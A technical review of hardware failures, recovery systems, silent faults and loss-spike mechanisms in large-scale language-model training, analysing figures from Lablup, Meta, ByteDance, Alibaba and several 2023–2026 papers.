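Lablup's software can automatically restart a failed job after a delay of about ten minutes. In 73 days of logs, Lablup found 12 chains of these retries, totaling 73 attempts, and four of the chains (33.3%) got back to training. Of the 104 sessions that people started by hand, 13 (12.5%) reached training.

This comparison unfairly favors automation, because a chain gets about six attempts on average, while each manual session counts on its own. If every attempt had an independent 12.5% chance, six attempts would succeed at least once 55% of the time. If each successful chain got back to training only once, 4 of 61 retries worked, or about 7%, which is worse than the manual rate. It is hard to conclude anything from 12 chains, since a 95% confidence interval for 4 successes out of 12 is about 10% to 65%.

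The difference in downtime is no more certain. Lablup reports a median of 1.9 hours for automatic recovery and 3.3 hours for manual recovery, but the automatic median comes from only four episodes. Two of these took 3.25 and 9.65 hours, so the other two must have taken about half an hour or less, and none took close to 1.9 hours. The 17 manual recoveries ranged from almost nothing to 53 hours.

Automatic retries seem to help when nobody is at work. Half of the manual restarts came within 2 minutes of the previous session's end, faster than the software's 11 minutes, but some took over seven hours. Lablup attributes the longest manual downtimes to failures at night and at weekends. Retrying also suits faults that a restart can fix. Three of the four successful retry chains needed only one retry, and one followed a contained memory error (XID 94), for which Nvidia recommends a restart.

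Most of the eight failed chains had causes that a restart could not fix, such as persistent communication errors. One job trained for 25.4 hours and then failed 30 times in a row. In another case, technicians had replaced some hardware without renewing the GPU licences, so the nodes could not rejoin the pool. The job could not start with fewer than 60 nodes, and the software kept retrying for hours. Lablup later switched to licences that aren't tied to particular machines.

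The cluster also had only three spares, and operators often ran small jobs on them to keep suspect nodes out of the main run. Three nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions. Lablup proposes giving the main job priority over these small jobs and waiting longer after each failed retry. These rules would be easy to program, but they would not have helped anyone find the expired licences.

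Lablup reports that the failed chains used 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7% of total training time. The two figures are consistent only if the 35 hours refer to the whole 480-GPU job, which would be about 17,000 GPU-hours.

### Effective training time

Effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on training steps that are kept, accounts for all these losses. Meta reports more than 90% for Llama 3. Over 54 days with 466 interruptions, this leaves an average of less than 17 minutes per interruption to notice the fault, restart, redo lost work and save checkpoints. Because interruptions were so frequent, Meta could not have reached 90% if engineers had diagnosed each one by hand.

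Meta gave no such figure for OPT-175B, but its published numbers allow an estimate. The run needed about $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, and each GPU performed 147 trillion per second. On 1,024 GPUs this comes to

$$\frac{4.3\times10^{23}}{1{,}024 \times 1.47\times10^{14}} \approx 2.86\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 33\ \text{days}$$

The run lasted 63 days, from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, although Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has said it took 56. The GPUs were therefore training for about 52% to 59% of the time. With 992 GPUs, the number in the paper, the range is 54% to 61%. The true share could be higher if the GPUs sometimes ran below their reported speed, because the calculation assumes a constant speed.

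That leaves 22 to 30 lost days, which would be five to seven hours for each of the roughly 105 restarts that hardware failures caused. The real figure must be lower, since some of the time went into rollbacks made because of the training loss, but it is still far more than 17 minutes. By Llama 3, Meta's clusters failed less often per GPU, but the larger job still failed several times as often, so most of the improvement must have come from faster recovery.

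Wan and colleagues at ByteDance report an even higher effective training time, up to 97%, for a three-month job on a smaller cluster of 9,600 GPUs. They list 175 resolved incidents, including 20 deliberate changes to code or data. Three percent of three months is about 65 hours, or an average of 22 minutes per incident, but the time varied widely. Once ByteDance's software had located the fault, a restart took 10 seconds after a GPU memory error and 93 seconds after a typical CUDA error. When the loss became "not a number", finding and fixing the cause took 71 minutes on average.

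Lablup does not report effective training time. Its 60-node sessions occupied the cluster 96.6% of the time, but this figure seems to include sessions that never reached training.

### Keeping the saved state close to the GPUs

Recent systems speed up recovery by keeping checkpoints in the servers' main memory instead of fetching them from remote storage. ByteDance's software copies the state to memory on the same machine and on another one while the network is otherwise idle. On 16,384 GPUs, a save blocked training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for the standard method in Megatron, a widely used training library. The job could therefore save after every step and lose less than 1% of its speed. Saving this often leaves almost no work to redo after a failure, so Young's formula is hardly needed to choose the interval between saves.

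FFTrainer also saves at every step. It backs up only the state that no other GPU holds, which cuts the amount of data to a tenth or less. Each machine sends its backup to a neighbour. If two neighbouring machines fail together, the backup is lost and the job falls back on an ordinary checkpoint, written every few hundred steps. Zhao and colleagues calculate that on 2,000 servers the backups in memory would suffice 99.5% of the time over a 12-hour period. Their formula assumes that machines fail independently, which would not hold in a power cut.

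TierCheck keeps state in three places. If only the software crashes, the job restores its state from memory on the same machine. If the machine fails, the job uses a copy on a neighbouring machine. Han and colleagues keep both copies in the same rack to reduce network traffic, so if the whole rack loses power, the job restores from remote storage. To keep the frequent saves small, TierCheck records only compressed changes in memory and writes complete checkpoints to storage less often. It recovered from software failures 3.6 to 6.9 times as fast as earlier systems, from machine failures 1.8 to 3.5 times as fast, and from rack failures 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast. The test cluster had only 16 GPUs, so these results are weak evidence of how TierCheck would perform on a job with thousands.

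*Leto* avoids loading a checkpoint at all when the hardware still works. Normally, when a training process crashes, everything it held in GPU memory is lost. Leto has a separate process own that memory, so the model survives the crash. A second copy of the training program, already running on the same GPUs with its connections set up, then takes over. Leto can also use extra data in the server's memory to reconstruct pages that a memory error has destroyed, and it can resume a parameter update that the crash interrupted.

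On 64 A100 GPUs, Leto cut recovery time from 88 seconds to 19. The time spent redoing lost work fell from 53 seconds to 5, and the time spent starting the replacement fell from 35 to 15. These gains apply only to failures that leave the hardware usable. When no failures were of this kind, Leto did slightly worse than the system it was compared with, with 83.7% effective training time against 84.5%. When a third were, Leto was 3.5 percentage points ahead. Its lead would probably be smaller at ByteDance, where restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures. The paper's figure of over 95% on 131,072 GPUs comes from a simulation in which every failure left the hardware usable.

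### Whether failures limit scaling

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs. It assumes one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours and calculates how many GPUs a run could use before failures came as fast as it could save checkpoints. The limit is about 70 million GPUs if each save goes to storage and takes 2.5 seconds, and about 560 million if it goes to the memory of other GPUs and takes 0.32 seconds. Larger clusters would also train larger models with larger checkpoints, but network capacity would grow too. Taking both into account, Epoch puts the limit at billions of GPUs or more.

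The argument works for checkpoints. It is weaker for failures in general, because Epoch's formula contains no restart time, even though the same article estimates that recovery took about five minutes for Llama 3. With five-minute restarts, a job would spend half its time restarting at 600,000 GPUs, less than a hundredth of Epoch's lower limit. At a million GPUs, the loss would be 63% by the simple formula. If a failure during a restart forces the job to start the restart over, the share of time left for training is

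$$e^{-R/M} = e^{-5/3} \approx 19\%$$

At a million GPUs, each restart would have to take no more than 20 seconds to keep the time lost to restarts below 10%. Leto's 19 seconds would barely meet that limit and FFTrainer's 29 seconds would exceed it, but both were measured on clusters thousands of times smaller, and setting up connections takes longer as a job grows.

One way to avoid this is to keep the rest of the job running when a machine fails. If each complete copy of the model occupies its own group of GPUs, the job can drop the group with the failed machine and continue on the others. According to Han and colleagues, Salpekar and colleagues' system for 100,000 GPUs works this way. Epoch also shows that a million-GPU cluster would need relatively few spares. It would lose about 20 of its 125,000 nodes an hour, so 480 spares would be enough even if each replacement took a day.

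Epoch is therefore probably right that there is no hard limit if teams do the engineering, which Epoch itself calls significant. Without that work, they would reach a limit at a much smaller scale. At Epoch's failure rate, a team that takes Lablup's 3.3 hours to restart after each failure would lose about 6% of its time on 1,000 GPUs and half of it on 15,000.

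## Faults that raise no alarm

The recovery times so far are all measured from when a person or program notices that something is wrong. Crashes are easy to notice because the job stops, usually with an error message and often with the name of the machine. Other faults leave the job running or give no usable message. Of ByteDance's 55,365 incidents, Wan and colleagues class 11% as "implicit": 5,506 hangs, 442 drops in speed and 148 cases in which a value such as the loss became "not a number" (NaN). These counts include only faults that somebody noticed. A slightly slow machine, a GPU that sometimes multiplies wrongly or a bug that makes the model learn less than it should can go unnoticed for weeks.

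### How a slow machine hides

In a slow-node fault, every GPU waits for the slowest one, which makes the slow GPU hard to identify. It first delays the GPUs that share its layers, then the next stage of its pipeline, and finally every other copy of the model, since none of them can finish averaging gradients without it.

*GREYHOUND* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) describes a job on four GPUs, one of which overheated and ran 20% slower than the rest. Utilization, a measure of how busy a GPU is, fell on all four at once because the healthy GPUs spent more time waiting. An operator watching these readings would have seen that the job was slow, but not which GPU was causing it. Network readings can also mislead, because a network card may report congestion that comes from another job on the same link or that doesn't harm the operator's own job.

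Lablup cites two production studies of how often jobs slow down like this. One is by Wu and colleagues, who examined a month of large jobs on a shared Alibaba cluster. The other is by Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, who studied pretraining jobs at ByteDance. Both found that slowdowns are common, but they blame different things:

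| | Wu and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Shared by many kinds of work | Reserved for training |
| Jobs | 27, on 512 to 1,024 GPUs | 3,079, on at least 128 GPUs |
| Period | July 2024 | January to May 2024 |
| Jobs affected | 59% | 42.5% |
| Cost | Jobs took 34.59% longer on average | 10.4% of all GPU-hours wasted |
| Main causes | Network congestion | Uneven division of work, pauses in Python |

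### Congestion at Alibaba

Sixteen of the 27 Alibaba jobs slowed down at some point, and a slow spell lasted 72 minutes on average. Network congestion alone explained 13 of the 16. *Falcon* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, attributes the other three to congestion combined with degraded GPUs. With only 27 jobs, the true share of affected jobs could easily be anywhere between 40% and 75%.

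Wu and colleagues could not instrument other people's production jobs, so they also ran hundreds of small, identical training jobs across the cluster as probes. Of 392 probes that ran on a single node, six slowed down, four because other programs were competing for the node's CPU and two because of a degraded GPU. Of 107 probes that ran across four nodes, 43 slowed down, all but one because of congestion. The four-node probes ran for about five hours each and the single-node probes for 70 to 90 minutes, so each set ran for roughly 530 hours in total. The four-node probes, which depended on the network between nodes, therefore had about seven times as many slowdowns in a similar amount of running time.

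### Uneven work at ByteDance

Lin and colleagues used a different method. They recorded how long each operation took in a sample of training steps, then simulated the same job as if all operations of one type had taken equally long. If the real job takes $T$ and the simulated one $T_{\text{ideal}}$, the slowdown and the wasted share of GPU-hours are

$$S = \frac{T}{T_{\text{ideal}}}, \qquad \text{waste} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}$$

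The researchers counted a job as affected if it was at least 10% slower than its simulated version. To check the simulator, they slowed one GPU in a test job by three different amounts. The measured slowdowns were 1.16, 1.40 and 2.03, and the simulator estimated 1.21, 1.42 and 1.98. A 34.59% delay like the one at Alibaba wastes about 26% of a job's GPU-hours (0.3459 / 1.3459).

The most common cause of slowdown was the last pipeline stage, which accounted for at least half of the slowdown in 39.3% of jobs. Engineers tend to give each stage the same number of layers, but the last stage also computes the logits and the loss. In a test job with nine layers per stage, computing the logits took over nine times as long as an ordinary layer, so the last stage's forward pass took about twice as long as the average stage's. Moving layers to earlier stages made the job 9.9% faster, but the work was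 still uneven because only whole layers can be moved.

Text length caused trouble in 21.4% of the slowed jobs. A model's attention mechanism compares each token with the others in its sequence, so its cost grows with the square of the sequence length. If a GPU's share of the batch contains sequences of lengths $s_1, s_2, \dots$, its time is roughly proportional to

$$\sum_i s_i^2$$

One sequence of 32,000 tokens takes 32 times as long as 32 sequences of 1,000, although both contain the same number of tokens. Lin and colleagues sorted the sequences so that each GPU got about the same amount of computation, and one job processed 23.9% more text in the same time.

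Another cause was Python's garbage collector, which pauses a program for up to hundreds of milliseconds while it frees unused memory. Processes pause at different times, and each pause holds up the whole job. ByteDance's engineers wrote an option that makes all processes collect at the same step, which improved one job by 12.6%. Few teams there use it, because someone has to choose the interval between collections separately for each job. If the interval is too long, the job runs out of memory and crashes.

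Faulty machines were rarely the main cause of slowdowns. The slowest 3% of GPUs accounted for more than half of the slowdown in only 1.7% of the slowed jobs, or about 22 jobs. Those jobs took about three times as long as they should have, compared with 1.28 times for the average slowed job.

### Why the two studies disagree

One difference between the clusters is that training jobs at Alibaba shared network links with other work. ByteDance had built more network capacity than its jobs needed and gave large jobs whole servers to themselves, so Lin and colleagues saw no slowdowns from competition between jobs.

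The studies also looked for different kinds of slowdown. Wu and colleagues looked for changes in a job's speed, so they would count a job with an overloaded last stage as healthy, because it is slow from its first step. Lin and colleagues compared each job with an ideal version of itself, which exposes permanent slowness, and found that most steps in a slowed job were about equally slow. The 59% and the 42.5% therefore measure different quantities, and a single job could have both kinds of slowdown.

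The small role of faulty machines at ByteDance may partly reflect which jobs were analysed. Lin and colleagues could analyse only 38.2% of the jobs, which accounted for 56.4% of the GPU-hours. They excluded every job that had restarted more than 15 times, and those jobs may well have run on some of the worst hardware.

Researchers expected larger jobs to be slower but found no clear sign of this. They suggest this may be partly because on-call engineers watch the largest jobs closely and tune them better. If so, the figures for large jobs reflect a good deal of skilled work, and a new team running the same software could do worse.

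### Finding the slow machine

ByteDance now draws a heatmap for each job. Each cell is a position in the job's layout, and darker cells mark slower workers. A faulty machine, an overloaded pipeline stage and uneven text lengths produce different patterns, which on-call engineers have learned to recognize. In its first month, the tool helped them find faulty machines in three cases, an overloaded stage in one and uneven text lengths in another.

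Wu and colleagues automated more of the work. Their system, GREYHOUND, times the calls that GPUs make to the communication library NCCL and watches for a lasting change in how long a training step takes. It then compares groups of GPUs to narrow the search, pauses the job briefly, and runs speed tests only within the suspicious groups. Once it has found the slow part, it can do nothing, give a slow GPU less work, rearrange the job so that a congested link carries less traffic, or restart from a checkpoint.

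The best response to a slowdown depends on how long it will last, which nobody knows in advance. GREYHOUND applies a rule from a textbook problem about whether to rent or buy skis when the length of the season is unknown. Renting until the fees equal the purchase price, and then buying, never costs more than about twice the best choice in hindsight. GREYHOUND starts with the response that has the least overhead and moves to one with more if the slowdown persists.

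Its diagnosis matched that of human inspectors for 498 of 499 probe jobs. On 256 GPUs it raised training speed by a factor of 1.58, but the researchers had created the slowdowns in that test themselves, and real ones may be less clear-cut. *GUARD* (2026), a system presented at the MLSys conference, also compares machines with their peers during training, and it tests nodes outside the job, first alone and then in groups.

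### Suspicion without measurements

Lablup's operators had no such tools. Their training program did not log the speed of individual steps, so they could detect a slow node only by noticing that one session ran slower than another. They assigned suspected nodes to small jobs based on these impressions, and three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the exclusions across 224 sessions.

This figure may overstate how concentrated the faults were. Each session left out three nodes, so if operators excluded the same three suspect nodes every time, those nodes would account for all of the exclusions. Most of these exclusions seem deliberate. Small jobs were running on gpu074 for 100% of the time it was out of the main job, on gpu086 for 97%, and on gpu119 for 69%.

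None of these three most excluded nodes had any of the ten GPU failures that Lablup located through XID codes, whereas another node, gpu071, had three. The operators may have spotted slow machines that produced no error codes, or they may have been avoiding some healthy ones out of habit. Lablup's data doesn't include each node's speed, so it can't be used to test either explanation.

Lablup also searched for early warnings of outright GPU failures. The cluster collected 751 kinds of measurement every 30 seconds, about 305 of them relevant. For each of the ten failures, Lablup compared the failing node with the 59 healthy ones in the job, and no single measurement stood out every time. In gpu071's first failure, its CPU's interrupt count fell from about 300,000 per interval to below 100,000, but only at the moment the GPU failed. When the node failed in a similar way three weeks later, a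 different measurement gave the strongest signal.

With only ten failures and hundreds of measurements to test, some measurements would probably have looked like good predictors by chance, so even a positive result would have needed confirmation on new failures. The analysis also doesn't cover slow nodes. Lablup counted four slow-node events in the period but had no error code to show which node was at fault and when.

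### Wrong numbers at full speed

With silent data corruption, a GPU returns a wrong result on time and without reporting an error. The error-correcting code in GPU memory protects stored numbers, but it does not check whether the processor multiplied them correctly.

One wrong number reaches every machine through the averaging of gradients. If one of $K$ GPUs adds an error $e$ to its gradient, all of them receive

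$$\bar g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k + \frac{e}{K}$$

All GPUs then apply the same wrong update, so the copies of the model still match, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Wan and colleagues point out that the averaging also hides where the error came from.

The harm this does depends on the size of the error. Suppose 1,000 GPUs each compute a gradient of 0.001 for some parameter, and one of them flips a bit in the exponent of its number. One possible flip multiplies the number by 256, which raises the average to about 0.00126, an error that hardly matters in one parameter for one step. Another flip multiplies the number by $2^{128}$, to about $3 \times 10^{35}$. The gradient norm then overflows, and the team at least sees that something has gone wrong.

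Small errors that recur are more insidious. AdamW divides each update by the usual size of the gradient, so a constant bias of 1% of that size moves a parameter by a hundredth of the learning rate at every step. Over 10,000 steps this adds up to 100 times the learning rate, unless the true gradient pushes the parameter back. An error in a stored parameter or optimizer average can also survive a restart, because the next checkpoint saves it and only earlier checkpoints are clean.

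The standard test is to replay part of the run by loading an old checkpoint, feeding in the same batches and comparing the results. Computers round after each addition, so a sum depends on the order of the additions, and the software has to fix that order so that two correct runs match to the last bit. Wan and colleagues report that after a manual restart, ByteDance sometimes rolls a job back several steps to check that the loss curves match exactly. Its engineers do this to verify new code, but a GPU that calculated wrongly in one of the two runs could also break the match.

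A mismatch shows only that some machine is faulty. To find which one, a team can split the machines into groups and have every group run the same small job. With 1,024 machines arranged in a 32-by-32 grid, the team can test the 32 rows at once and then the 32 columns. The faulty machine is where the failing row and column cross.

Replaying works only if the error recurs during the test. If the error shows up in one replay out of ten, a team needs 29 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. ByteDance had a GPU fault that appeared irregularly and only with certain types of data, and its engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines responsible.

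NaN values, like illegal memory accesses, can have several causes. ByteDance's engineers traced four cases of NaN values in large jobs, three to the infrastructure and one to their own code. Bad training data and numerical rounding can also produce NaN values.

Few people get experience with this kind of fault. Llama 3's six recorded cases amount to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a team training on 1,000 GPUs for two months would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none. The true rate must be higher, since the count excludes errors that nobody noticed.

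### Bugs behind a healthy loss curve

A software bug can damage a run even when every machine works. Training tends to reduce the loss despite the bug, so a model with a badly initialized layer may still learn, but less well. The loss curve then has the usual shape, and a team can't tell that the loss should be lower without something to compare it with.

In a recorded discussion in April 2025 about GPT-4.5's training, OpenAI staff described a bug that was hard to trace. It caused occasional illegal memory accesses and several other problems that seemed unrelated. Team members voted on the most likely cause, and the correct one, PyTorch's summation function, got the fewest votes. Almost everyone trusted the function because so many people use it, but it failed on a rarely used code path that only certain data triggered. When an engineer fixed it, all the symptoms went away. OpenAI has not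 published how much training time it lost to the bug.

A bug in Hugging Face's 2025 run for its 3-billion-parameter model, SmolLM3, did clearer harm. The loss was falling normally and benchmark scores were rising. After about a trillion tokens, the team compared those scores with the ones its older 1.7-billion-parameter model, SmolLM2, had reached at the same stage. The new model was behind, though it should have been ahead because it was larger.

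The team suspected tensor parallelism, which it had not used for SmolLM2, and confirmed this with smaller training runs. The program had given every GPU in a tensor-parallel group the same random seed, so slices of the model that should have started with different random values started out identical. The fix took one line of code. The team restarted from the beginning, losing about a trillion tokens of training out of a planned 11 trillion.

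The team noticed the problem because it had already trained a similar model and kept the intermediate scores. A team new to pretraining has no such model. It could compare its model with intermediate checkpoints that others have published, but it would have to think of doing so, and differences in data and vocabulary would make the comparison less exact.

*K2-Horizon* reports an unexplained drop in test scores during mid-training, the phase after pretraining that uses more carefully selected data. At 20,000 steps into the first stage of mid-training, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's score fell by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 on the school mathematics test GSM8K. The loss did not spike. By the next checkpoint the K2 Team evaluated, both scores were higher than before the drop. The team's largest model had similar but milder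 drops on two other tests late in mid-training, also without a noticeable change in the loss.

The test scores may have dropped because the model briefly answered in a format that the tests marked as wrong. Mid-training had just introduced conversations and records of AI agents at work, and a change in how the model phrases its answers would hardly affect a loss averaged over 20 million tokens per step. A damaged checkpoint or a fault in the evaluation could also explain the drop. Testing the same checkpoint again could at least rule out a one-off evaluation error. The K2 Team's automatic monitor tracks only the training loss, so it could not have caught the drop.

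## Why the loss spikes or diverges

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the loss above its recent level. Spikes are easy to see but hard to explain, and the loss may or may not recover. If the loss rises and does not come back down without intervention, the run has diverged. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on the Ling language models of about 300 billion parameters, separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push test scores close to random guessing.

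Researchers have proposed several mechanisms. A few have some support from very large runs, but most of the controlled experiments used models with about a billion parameters or fewer, often at learning rates far above normal.

### Out-of-date averages in Adam

AdamW divides each parameter's step by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradient suddenly grows, $v$ stays too small for a while, and the steps can be too large.

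Suppose a parameter has long had a steady gradient of 1. Then $m$ and $v$ are both 1, and the parameter moves by one learning rate per step. If the gradient jumps to $k$, the next update, in learning rates, is

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} = \frac{\beta_1 + (1-\beta_1)k}{\sqrt{\beta_2 + (1-\beta_2)k^2}}$$

If a gradient jumps from its usual value of 1 to 30, the numerator of Adam's update rises to 3.9 with $\beta_1 = 0.9$. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v$ rises only to 1.9, so the update is $3.9/1.38$, or 2.8 times its usual size. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, $v$ rises to 46 in the same step, so the update is $3.9/6.78$, or 0.6 times its usual size.

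If the gradient stays at 30, the gap between the two settings widens, because $m$ catches up within a few dozen steps while $v$ can take thousands:

| Steps after the jump | Update with β2 = 0.999 | Update with β2 = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 1.0 |

Gradient clipping does not reliably prevent this, because it acts on the norm of the whole gradient. If a layer's gradients are normally tiny, they can grow thirtyfold without changing that norm much.

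Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues, in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, looked for this lag in models that match images with captions, the largest with about a billion parameters. For each layer they tracked

$$R = \sqrt{\text{mean}\left(\frac{g^2}{v}\right)}$$

which stays near 1 when $v$ is up to date and rises well above 1 when it lags. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight steps after a jump of $R$ in the layer that first processes the image. By chance, a spike would have followed such a jump only 1% of the time. In the other layers, $R$ did not predict spikes.

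Lowering $\beta_2$ removed the spikes, but lowering it too far slowed learning. The researchers preferred update clipping, which divides a layer's learning rate by $R$ whenever $R$ exceeds 1. On their largest model, update clipping and ordinary gradient clipping both stopped the instability, but the model trained with update clipping was more accurate.

The evidence is good for these models but applies less to language models, whose first layer looks up a vector for each token instead of processing an image. *COPUS* (2026), which describes a system that changes the batch size during language-model training, also gives an out-of-date $v$ as the cause of spikes that occur when the batch grows. The system raises the learning rate at the same time, and this may matter more. A larger batch usually gives less noisy and therefore smaller gradients, so the old $v$ should be too large, which would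 make the steps smaller. The loss recovered from all of these spikes within a few steps.

### Curvature above the stability limit

Adam can also become unstable without any sudden change in the data. The explanation starts from plain gradient descent, which moves a parameter by the learning rate times its gradient. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction looks like $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\theta^2$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature. The gradient is $\kappa\theta$, so one step gives

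$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\kappa\theta = (1-\eta\kappa)\,\theta$$

The parameter approaches the minimum only if $|1-\eta\kappa| < 1$, which means the curvature $\kappa$ must be below $2/\eta$. Above that limit, every step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 25, each step multiplies the distance by 1.5, and after ten steps the parameter is about 58 times as far away.

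Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, apply the same limit to the curvature as Adam rescales it. Leaving out a correction that matters only early in training, and the tiny $\epsilon$, the condition for a single parameter is

$$\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\cdot\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{v}} < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

As training succeeds, gradients in some layers shrink and $v$ shrinks with them. The left side grows even if the shape of the loss does not change, and eventually it can cross the limit. The gradient then starts to grow, but $v$ keeps falling until the squared gradient exceeds it:

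$$v_t - v_{t-1} = (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

During this delay the instability gets worse. Once the gradient is large enough to raise $v$, the steps shrink and the loss recovers.

In a single-parameter test with $\beta_2 = 0.99$, the rescaled curvature crossed the limit at step 782, but $v$ did not start to rise until step 845. With $\beta_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$, $v$ followed the gradient closely and the loss only oscillated.

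A brief crossing is harmless, and so is a crossing in a direction in which the parameters are not moving. Bai and colleagues therefore measure the curvature along the gradient:

$$\kappa_{\text{grad}} = \frac{g^\top \hat H g}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives after Adam's rescaling. Measurements from single batches are noisy, so for a transformer of about 10 million parameters the researchers took the lowest value over three consecutive steps. This minimum exceeded $2/\eta$ at all seven spikes and at no other time. Because it also depends on the following step, the researchers can confirm a spike only slightly late.

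*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) independently supports measuring curvature along the direction of movement. In a small transformer trained on a laptop with plain gradient descent, several of the largest curvatures exceeded the limit of $2/\eta$ by 5% to 14%, but the curvature along the actual step equaled the limit and training did not diverge.

In their largest test, Bai and colleagues trained a language model with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the loss spiked several times. Around one spike, between steps 14,250 and 14,400, gradients in some layers shrank beforehand, and the curvature along the gradient then rose above the limit. Lower values of $\beta_2$ gave fewer spikes.

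This last result fits the theory, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that $v$ lags behind a sudden jump in the gradient. The curvature measurement distinguishes the two explanations better, but it covers only one representative spike. Bai and colleagues have a full proof only for a single parameter, and they say the measurement takes a great deal of compute for models much above 200 million parameters. Their main remedy, a $\beta_2$ of 0.95 or less, was already common in large runs, including OPT-175B, which used 0.95 and still had trouble with its loss.

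### Spikes at 546 billion parameters

This remedy did not keep Meta's larger models stable. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) describes four language models, all trained with $\beta_2 = 0.95$. The models with 7 and 30 billion parameters did not diverge, the one with 65 billion was moderately unstable, and the one with 546 billion had prominent loss spikes. The loss recovered from most of these spikes without intervention within about a dozen steps.

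The lag alone can hardly explain them. At $\beta_2 = 0.95$, even a lasting thirtyfold jump makes a steady parameter's update only about 10% larger than usual. Molybog and colleagues instead blame gradients that stay alike from one step to the next. In healthy training, the gradient of a typical parameter is mostly noise. Its average $m$ is then close to zero, and the updates across a layer form a bell curve. For purely random gradients of constant size, the width of this curve is

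$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1}{1.9}} \approx 0.23$$

learning rates. If the gradient instead keeps the same sign and size for many steps, $m/\sqrt{v}$ approaches $+1$ or $-1$. Were this to happen throughout a layer, the layer's total update would be over four times as large as before, with no increase in the gradients at all. Molybog and colleagues argue that such an update can also point in a direction that has almost nothing to do with reducing the loss.

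The theory may explain why the largest run was the least stable. Its batch had 65,536 samples, compared with 8,192 for the 30- and 65-billion-parameter models. A larger batch averages out more noise, which leaves the gradients more alike. But the four models also differed in depth, width and learning rate, so their results cannot isolate the effect of batch size.

Molybog and colleagues blame Adam because it was the only element they saw that all large-scale training experiments so far had in common. This is a weak argument, since those experiments also shared the transformer architecture. The researchers say that settling the matter would require a comparable run with a different optimizer.

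### Growing attention scores

Other explanations concern numbers inside the model. In an attention layer, each token has a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$. The layer scores how much token $i$ should draw on token $j$, and a softmax, the same formula that turns logits into probabilities, converts the scores into weights:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_n e^{s_{in}}}$$

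Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. Because the score multiplies a query by a key, doubling both quadruples the score. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token gets 73% of the weight. Doubling the queries and keys once raises the gap to 4 and that token's share to 98%. Doubling them again puts nearly all the weight on one token. A small change in the parameters can then switch the weight from one token to another and abruptly change the layer's output.

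Growth in query and key lengths can reinforce itself. The derivative of the attention logit $s_{ij}$ with respect to the query is $k_j/\sqrt{d}$, so a longer key gives the query a larger gradient, and a longer query does the same for the key. *QUEST* (2026) describes how tokens that help reduce the loss get longer keys, which can then lengthen the related queries.

A Google team led by Mostafa Dehghani ran into this problem while training an image model with 22 billion parameters. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced it in small language models by raising the learning rate. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates. The queries and keys grew longer but did not become better aligned, so they attribute the growth of the attention scores to the increase in length. Their experiments concern slow divergence,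 so they are not direct evidence about brief spikes.

The usual remedy is to normalize queries and keys before multiplying them. *IMU-1* (2026) gives this version:

$$s_{ij} = \gamma\,\frac{q_i}{\text{RMS}(q_i)}\cdot\frac{k_j}{\text{RMS}(k_j)}, \qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_n x_n^2}$$

Each normalized vector has length $\sqrt{d}$, so the score cannot exceed $\gamma d$ no matter how large the original vectors become. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues used a related form of normalization to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, about 2,500 times the peak rate used for OPT-175B.

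The bound depends on $\gamma$, which the model learns, so it can loosen during training. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a report on a model for tabular data, describes a run in which the learned factors kept growing despite normalization. The loss hardly changed, and the gradient norm rose only later. The developers then removed the learned factors. In *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), by contrast, the largest score of a 400-million-parameter model levelled off over 100 billion tokens, even with learned factors. The models and data differ so much that neither result establishes whether a much larger language model would need the stricter version.

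Normalization has other drawbacks. *QUEST* argues that it forces every token's attention to be equally sharp, which limits what the model can express. Normalization also conflicts with multi-head latent attention (MLA), a design that saves memory by storing a compressed form of the keys. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) calls ordinary normalization unsuitable for MLA and instead limits how fast the attention scores can change. That method made training about 10% faster than normalization did, but the tests covered one model for only 5,000 steps. *QK-Normed MLA* later offered a way to normalize without storing the full keys.

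Clipping changes the weights rather than the attention formula. If the largest score $s$ in part of a layer exceeds a limit $\tau$, the training program multiplies the query and key weight matrices by $\sqrt{\tau/s}$ each, which brings the score back to $\tau$. In the 400-million-parameter comparison, clipping kept the largest score near the limit, whereas normalization kept it lower and produced fewer large jumps in the gradient norm.

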